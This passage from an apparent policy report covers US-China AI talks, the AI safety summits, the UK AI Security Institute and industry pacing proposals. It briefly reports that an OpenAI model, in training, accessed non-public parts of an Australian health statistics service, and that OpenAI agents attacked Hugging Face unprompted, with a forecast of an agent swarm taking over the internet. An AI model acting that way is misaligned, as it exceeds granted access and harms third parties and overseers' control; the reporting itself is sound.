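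Other officials handled some of the military questions. A working group on crisis communication between the two armed forces met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, as the Chinese defence ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But it was Bessent who told the press about the presidents' understanding on military AI, so someone will have to convey it from the Treasury to the officers whose conduct it is supposed to govern.

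### What the two governments announced

After the September summit, the White House said the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would create a channel for "SI incidents". Berkowitz reported that Bessent had concentrated on that channel in the pre-summit meetings. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts CBS cited saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

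The two sides used different names for the forum. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House announced that both countries would say "super intelligence" instead. China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" on 28 September, according to a Xinhua report in Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Asked by a reporter whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo replied that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel.

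AI researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for systems far more capable than any human, which most of them would say do not yet exist, while Trump uses it for AI in general. The difference may be only stylistic, but it could cause trouble in a binding agreement. If the agreement covered "SI incidents" without defining them, a government that wanted to hide an accident could claim that the system involved was ordinary AI.

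Bessent described the American plans on 10 November at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, asked for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能* (2026). The Chinese report attributes the plans for AI testing and alerts only to Bessent.

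Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differed. Xinhua reported in Global Times (2026) that Xi spoke of human control over AI in general, while Bessent, on American television the next day, spoke of major military operations. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

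| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Serious incidents | A direct channel for prompt alerts | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Testing before release | An exchange of best practices | Absent from the public summary of the September agreement |
| Human control | A person involved in every major military operation | AI always under human control, with no mention of armies |

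Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, or when and how the countries would apply them. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

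Officials have a forum for settling such points. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report whose title announces the start of the China-US AI dialogue, gave 27 November as the date of the next session. It said that the two teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants through the trade mechanism. The date comes from that one report, and the governments had still not announced one by 17 November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal is close to Bessent's item on testing, but Abiri frames it as a duty, while Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices.

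### What should follow an alert

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. EconoTimes found that officials have not publicly specified which incidents a government should report, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent did not say on 10 November whether the channel was working yet.

OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell Washington. A U.S. official would then have had to judge whether it was serious enough to report and, if so, explain to Beijing that a company's software had done this without orders. Chinese officials would have had to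 decide whether to believe that explanation, perhaps while their own security services were describing a cyberattack.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common idea of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

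Governments also have a reason not to report accidents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that reporting an accident does a government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and revealed secrets. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the other side finds out, and then a 10% chance that the other side assumes an attack and responds in a way that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, which is less than the harm from reporting, so the government stays silent. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the expected harm from silence would be 5, and the government would report. Governments would therefore use a voluntary channel mainly to report accidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway.

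An agreed reporting threshold changes this calculation because hiding an accident above it would break a promise. If discovery of the broken promise added a loss of 20 in trust, the expected loss from silence would be 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3, and the government would do better to report. To write such a threshold, negotiators need engineers who know what kinds of accident happen and how soon a company would notice them, and lawyers who can turn that knowledge into a rule simple enough for an official to apply at any hour.

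Staffing matters just as much. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which began in 1963 as a pair of teleprinters. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so the line depended on translators who were always on duty. Even a well-staffed line can fail if one side chooses not to answer. In February 2023, after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Negotiators would have to get each side to commit to replying, as well as to providing a telephone number.

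### Language and knowledge of China

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting shows why negotiators need colleagues who read Chinese. Global Times reported in English that Xi warned of the "safety risks" of AI, while Rediff reported that he spoke of security risks. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to accidents and loss of control, and "security" to spies, hackers and armies. An American who read only one translation could easily misjudge what worries Xi.

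A specialist would also know how much of a statement is new. China had already used Xi's language about keeping AI under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The phrase sounds like a concession to people who fear losing control of AI, but Xi accepted no new limit by repeating it in his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen. The repetition still has some value because it gave the phrase a president's authority.

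Good linguists can create agreement as well as notice when it is missing. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died, and China detained the American crew. The US ambassador secured the crew's release with a letter saying that his country was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance. Chinese media translated this with a phrase closer to a formal apology, while American officials told their public that they had not apologised. Someone drafting an AI incident notice might instead want wording so plain that a tired official cannot misread it in either language.

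Foreign ministries train people in these skills over many years. Fu Ying, for example, rose from interpreter to vice minister. Parts of the AI safety community recognised the need for these skills early, and the community has built up a smaller supply of people who have them. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Chhabra had worked, translates Chinese documents on technology and employs analysts who read them. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work with roots in effective altruism, paid for most of the center's early work. In Beijing, Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, which explains Chinese safety research to foreigners and foreign research to Chinese readers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, has advised some of its readers to specialise in China and AI.

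### The AI safety community's part in the talks

The community did almost all the organising of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, helped set them up with the Safe AI Forum, a group created to run them. Participants included Bengio and Russell, who are among the best-known scientists warning of severe harm from AI. The choice of participants gave the series unusual technical authority, but it also meant that most people in the room were already worried. That makes agreement easier to reach but less informative about what governments would accept.

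The community's role elsewhere was smaller. A think tank and a university ran the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, and a general and a diplomat led them. A mediation firm brought the companies to Geneva in 2023, although some policy staff at Anthropic and OpenAI belonged to the community or had close ties to it.

Chhabra is the clearest personal link between the community and the official talks. He came to the National Security Council from a centre that the community's largest funder had launched, and later joined Anthropic. The community's money therefore helped train one of the officials who led the first talks. In government he also helped design the 2022 controls on chip exports to China, which were the main obstacle to the talks and which the Chinese delegation protested against in Geneva. People who wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI would regard the controls and the talks as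 consistent, since they thought a lead would give more time for safety work, but Chinese officials had no reason to see it that way.

The unofficial dialogues are harder to connect to anything governments agreed. The United States made its commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, before the scientists' dialogues existed. China's phrase about human control appeared in the same month as the scientists' first meeting, too early for the meeting to have produced it. Bessent put testing before release on his list in 2026. The scientists had called for it, but so had companies and other governments. The Pugwash scientists could at least point to one idea, the sealed seismic station, that the Soviet government took up within months of a meeting.

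The unofficial talks may also have had effects that left no public record. Yao and Zhang are prominent in China, and officials there could have heard from them that serious foreign scientists feared losing control of AI. American officials could have learned from Brookings which topics their counterparts would refuse to discuss. Conveners can gather better evidence of such effects with little effort by recording which officials they briefed and on what, then checking later whether the ideas appeared in government texts. Some of these records would have to stay private for years.

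Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Experts outside government could prepare a list of such information and, more usefully, a list of sample incidents for the alert channel, both without having to guess what Trump or Xi wants.

### How far leaders' interests set the limits

A sceptic could still doubt that negotiating skill made much difference, because Trump and Xi decide how much cooperation suits them and officials then write down the result. The events of autumn 2026 offer some support for this view. At the end of September, CBS reported, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead, and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. Bessent led the American side throughout,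 so a change of negotiator cannot explain Trump's change of position.

The president's position at home had changed more. According to KJZZ, a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth of data centres, and the Republicans had suffered losses. These events gave him reasons to look careful about AI, whoever was negotiating with He Lifeng.

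The limits of the new policy also reflect his interests. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said at the same press conference, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He said China should get only older chips, and perhaps none. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concludes that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. China has an equally plain interest in closing the gap. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could all strain the détente.

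The sceptical view explains the limits of these talks better than it explains what they achieved within those limits. Bessent worked on the incident channel in September, when Trump was still resisting guardrails. By the time Trump changed his mind, a forum already existed and the two sides had a meeting due that month. Without that preparation he could have announced the same intention, but no officials would have had the job of pursuing it. The contrast between Geneva and Lima in 2024 supports the same conclusion. The same two presidents were in office and neither country's basic interests had shifted much in the six months between the meetings, yet a narrow question in Lima produced a joint statement and a broad agenda in Geneva did not. Biden's approaching departure may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing the question.

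The incident channel will be a fairer test of negotiating skill than the summits were. Both presidents have endorsed it, it doesn't require either country to give up its chips or its lead, and neither leader is likely to care personally whether an intrusion into a statistics service counts as reportable. If officials still haven't agreed on a reporting threshold after several more rounds, it will be harder to blame the presidents' interests. More likely causes would be a shortage of technical staff or negotiators without the authority to commit their own agencies.

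## The AI safety summits and the UK AI Security Institute

The United States and China both signed a joint text on AI at the first AI Safety Summit, six months before their officials met in Geneva in 2024. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit team had about ten weeks to arrange it. During the same months, the British government was building an organisation to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute.

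### Preparing the Bletchley summit

Leaders at a summit mostly approve what their *sherpas*, the officials who prepare it, have already negotiated. Sunak gave this work to two people, neither of whom came from AI safety research. Jonathan Black, the conventional choice, was a career official who had been Britain's G7 and G20 sherpa, deputy national security adviser and, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*, a senior Brexit negotiator. Matt Clifford was an investor whose firm, Entrepreneur First, helps people start technology companies. When the UK government announced the appointments, it noted that hardly anyone from the private sector had held this kind of diplomatic role.

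A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs how his team had prepared for it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The team talked to the White House and the US Commerce Department every week and, towards the end, every day. It also spent a lot of time with the European Commission. Clifford dealt with the Chinese government too, and did some Track 2 work over the summer.

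Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to reconsider inviting China and to work with allies instead. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). China accepted, but in October it was still unclear whether its delegation would come (Chatham House, 2023, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*). Sunak's deputy, Oliver Dowden, said publicly that some sessions might not be appropriate for China to join (Fortune, 2023).

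Sunak's team dealt with both problems through the timetable. Every country attended the first day, which covered risks in general. On the second day, Sunak chaired a meeting of "like-minded" governments and AI companies about security testing, while his technology secretary chaired a separate meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, including China, about a shared scientific report. Clifford told MPs that his team had planned this split early, because testing involved intelligence agencies and because Chinese and Western AI companies served different customers anyway. In Putnam's terms, the split enlarged Britain's win-set, because Sunak could include China and still tell his own party that it had no part in the security talks.

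The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage on the opening day, two weeks after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Wu signed the declaration, although he said in his speech that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which one analyst took as a reference to those controls.

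### What the countries signed

The 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, so officials must have settled nearly all the wording before ministers arrived. Clifford declined to describe the negotiations, but he named three unresolved questions. Countries disagreed about whether companies should release powerful models openly, so that anyone can copy and alter them. They also disagreed about whether "safety" should include bias and unequal economic effects. The third question was what countries that buy AI but don't build it should get from any arrangement.

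Even the meaning of "frontier AI" was contentious initially. The drafters avoided these disputes by keeping the text general. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on identifying risks, but took on no obligations. Clifford called the result a communiqué and said that in the summer his team would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

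The most concrete result came from the smaller meeting, where nine AI developers agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The governments were the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Clifford told MPs that China took no part in that session. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that China had signed the pledge too, but Clifford's account is more reliable because he helped run the summit.

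Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credits his think tank's staff with helping to outline the idea of an AI institute and with arguing for an international scientific panel and the testing pledge. A think tank has an interest in claiming such influence, but all three ideas did appear among the summit's results. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* noted that the summit had not been guaranteed to produce concrete announcements.

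Clifford's appointment ended that week. An MP asked whether Britain should make the job permanent, given that summits would now be held about every six months. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, said his department had not decided.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings. Clifford said that both had accepted them as AI *safety* summits, but that the hosts would decide the content.

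Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration whose title listed innovation and inclusion alongside safety. The more important text was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish, before the French summit, a safety framework that set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explained how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

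The deadline was well drafted, because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework on time. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and no government could punish a company for ignoring them.

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment in French AI, and safety became one theme among several. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national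 security. Stronger language on security might have won over the British, but the Americans objected to the whole direction of the text.

In February 2026, India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the first of the summits in a developing country, and it focused more on countries that buy AI. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, although the head of the American delegation told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The American endorsement therefore suggests that the declaration committed its supporters to little.

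| Summit | What the host stressed | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | General declaration, with a separate testing pledge | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Companies' safety commitments | 16 companies, later 20 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and public benefit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, without the US and UK |
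| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | Voluntary declaration on sharing benefits | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China |

Skilled sherpas, the officials who negotiate for leaders before a summit, secured one good text at Bletchley, but their preparation could not bind the next host. The two results of Bletchley that lasted, the scientific report and the UK AI Security Institute, each had its own staff. The report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has a secretariat in the British government and appeared again in 2025 and 2026.

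### How the institute hired its staff

The institute began in spring 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had recently argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like" AI. He recruited an advisory board that included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, where taskforce staff opened each roundtable by presenting early findings.

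Mian admitted that officials had worried about attracting good researchers. Civil service law normally requires fair and open competition for every post. AI companies typically take a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates government hiring and can legally make exceptions. In 2024 it agreed with the institute on "class approvals", which let the institute fill a limited number of posts of a given type without requesting approval for each one. In return, the institute had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report on its use of the exceptions. The commission later raised the limit and offered the method to other organisations.

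These appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a research engineer and a technical engagement lead, each hired for 24 months. The institute hired faster this way, but it has to replace or reappoint some specialists every two years.

Officials solved the pay problem by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary salary, which left the government's pay scales unchanged. In one advertisement for a technical programme manager, the AI Security Institute offered a base salary of £55,805 at the middle level plus an allowance of £49,195 to £59,195, roughly doubling the pay. Most technical offers came to between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an AI Security Institute notice on a job board. Frontier companies pay their researchers far more, so money alone can't explain why people joined. Mian thought that some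 came from industry because they agreed that companies should not assess their own work.

The AI Security Institute's technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its progress report, to more than 100 in 2026, when the institute had about 200 staff. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but it has to follow the civil service nationality rules for other jobs, according to its *Careers* page. The special arrangements were therefore mainly for people who could test models. Britain already employed diplomats and administrators, and the institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, was a career civil servant.

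### Access to the companies' models

Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the taskforce access to their models. Turning this into contracts was slow. Clifford said the agreements were very complex because they touched on trade secrets, intellectual property and security. The institute asked to use each model in whatever form the public would get, but didn't ask for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also asked for "logging-free" access, meaning that the company would not use the testers' questions in later models. Otherwise a company's records might have shown which biological or cyber threats worried the intelligence services.

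Clifford acknowledged that the companies could withdraw at any time. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release. By that November, British and American testers had published a joint study of an Anthropic model they had examined before its release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that the institute does not approve or ban models. This probably made companies more willing to give it access. Its staff share their findings with the companies, which can use them to improve their safeguards.

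In autumn 2026 the main obstacle to the institute's testing of new models was the US government. News organisations reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute published a letter saying that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited conversations with the Americans, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described testing as having resumed after an American block, though ministers had never confirmed that Britain had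 lost access generally.

Settling that dispute required people the White House would listen to, however much the institute improved its testing methods. Narayan himself warned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any outcome being permanent.

### Surviving a new government and a new name

Sunak lost the July 2024 election to the Labour Party under Keir Starmer. Labour kept the institute, though new governments often close their predecessors' projects and this one was closely tied to Sunak. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI *Security* Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

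Kyle's new remit narrowed the institute's work. At Bletchley, its staff had shown ministers that a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class, and the new remit left no obvious place for such a study. In October 2025 the institute made Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, its interim director. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) interpreted the appointment as a further step away from safety. This is only partly right, because the institute still lists research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and has awarded more than £27 million for it to over 60 teams.

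The institute probably survived partly because it had been promised funding for years ahead, the intelligence agencies had been involved from the start, and its supporters were useful to both parties. Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, became Starmer's AI adviser. When he left in July 2025, Starmer replaced him with Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute under Sunak, returned as its director in August 2026 (UKTN, 2026, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*).

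By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. Burnham's government put Ilott in charge of an AI taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A columnist in Mint's *AI oversight* put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent.

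In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a director in *Director AISI*. It sought "an exceptional builder of institutions" who had built coalitions and advised ministers under pressure. Candidates needed a strong understanding of AI or the ability to acquire it quickly. The director runs policy, national security and operations, and shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who runs the science.

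### How many staff came from the AI safety community

The institute does not publish how many of its staff came from the AI safety community, but the careers of its leaders are public.

| Person | Post at the institute | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Civil servant |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Intelligence official |
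| Henry de Zoete | Director | Government adviser and company founder |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | Technology policy adviser |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, now vice-chair | AI governance researcher, then governance lead at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield | Research directors | Oxford professors |

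Of these nine people, only Leung and Irving had built careers in AI safety. Leung had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford with roots in effective altruism. She helped build the institute's technical research, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and Narayan credited her with securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine. Her career shows that the community supplies more than researchers. Irving had led an alignment team at DeepMind, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, and shaped the institute's science from early 2024. None of the three directors came from the community.

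The community's share was probably higher among the technical staff, because safety groups had trained many of the people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the taskforce also hired safety groups as contractors, including ARC Evals (later METR) and Apollo Research. Mian told MPs that some of the organisations his officials relied on were quite small.

The American institute, founded at the same time, divided the work similarly. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a lawyer who had been an economic adviser in the White House. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, became its head of AI safety.

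### The network of institutes and the EU AI Office

Other governments copied the British model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the institute a blueprint for a growing network. Ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formally launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 and began joint testing exercises. Such a network lets testers compare methods, but members don't have to act on the results. It also depends on each government's politics. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name, and in December the network dropped the word too.

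The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024 inside the European Commission, enforces the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. British officials have no such powers, so they have to ask developers for information and access to their models.

The European Commission's AI Office has had more trouble hiring than the UK institute. The Commission planned for about 140 staff and had roughly 125 in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the law. It offered many technical specialists temporary contracts starting at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances, and generally required EU citizenship. The director, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist who has spent most of her career at the Commission. Both bodies wanted to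 hire many of the same people, so Britain's exceptions to its pay and nationality rules seem to explain much of its success.

Members of the community did influence the AI Office's work from outside. In 2024 the office appointed independent experts, including Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, to lead the drafting of a code of practice that shows developers how to comply with the law. Over about ten months they had to reconcile comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final code, while Meta refused. The work required drafting and bargaining skills, which at least some people from the community had.

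### Work in standards bodies

Standards committees write much of the detail in technology law. A legislature may require "appropriate" risk management and leave a committee to specify what that involves. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard counts as complying with the matching part of the law, so the wording of a standard can matter as much as the wording of the act.

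National standards bodies nominate experts to these committees, which circulate drafts, answer comments one by one and vote. A single standard can take years. Large technology companies employ people full-time to attend. Safety groups send few people, and most of them fit the work around research, teaching and fundraising. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies.

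Companies have good reasons to sit on standards committees, since they know what engineers can carry out. An expert who misses three meetings may find that the others have already settled the definition she cared about. The European committee deals mainly with high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so adding safety delegates there would have only a limited effect on frontier models. International committees work on broader AI standards, and the same few people from universities and non-profits tend to attend both those committees and the OECD and UN advisory groups.

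A standards delegate needs enough technical knowledge to propose a workable clause, the patience to defend it through many drafts, and an employer who will pay for several years of this work. Funders find the work hard to judge, because a delegate's main achievement may be preventing a company from deleting a sentence.

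## AI companies' attempts to agree on the pace of development

Frontier companies share some safety information through a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, but this does not cover how fast they develop their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders planned a charter, an executive board and an outside advisory board, according to a reprint of their launch statement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, previously directed an initiative on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution (BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*).

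In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get round safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Forum described the agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* and reported a year later in *Progress Update* that it had set up procedures for sharing the information.

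The list does not include training schedules, computing power or release dates. A company can tell a rival about a weakness without revealing its business plans, but discussing its release dates would reveal them. Whoever runs the Forum therefore needs to find subjects that lawyers at all six companies will let their engineers discuss. Musk's company SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

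OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in 2025, when each tested the other's models. But as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, they tested only publicly available models. An agreement on pace would have to cover models that nobody outside the company developing them has seen.

### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the offer and explains why a company would achieve little by pausing alone.

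On 28 July, 1,134 employees of rival companies, including staff of smaller labs such as Thinking Machines, published "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Within days, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories.

Mowshowitz attributes the number of signatures to how the letter was written. The organisers asked the government to prepare the means of slowing AI development, not to slow it now. They wrote "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and they did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. OpenAI could therefore endorse the letter as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Because of the same choices, signing the letter did not require anyone to make immediate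 changes.

A 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on severe risks from technology, had asked for much more. It called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. The 2026 signatories had more influence over the companies because they worked there and would be hard to replace. Amodei describes how this influence works in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices.

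Organising employees across rival companies takes tact and good drafting, and in this case it also needed legal advice. The customers who sued four AI companies in September cite the July letter as a sign that collusion had already begun, Huamani reported. They quote the signatories' phrase about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The companies also disagreed that summer about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Shortly before the pacing letter, other technology companies signed a letter supporting such models. Anthropic didn't sign. It said it had never asked for a ban on them but warned about their misuse. A pacing agreement would have to deal with this disagreement, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

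### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down AI development. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached that forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test in which the attack occurred. His case for slowing down depends less on that timeline than on his claim that one or two extra years of research on current models would greatly reduce the risk.

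In the first of his three steps, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, who would work like the supervisors stationed in some large banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things the companies could restrict: the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was for governments to take.

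Sam Altman made the only specific promise in reply, writing that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access and would "have more to share soon" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right", did not commit him to any policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied without endorsing the plan, arguing that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who did not buy the product, as happened at Hugging Face.

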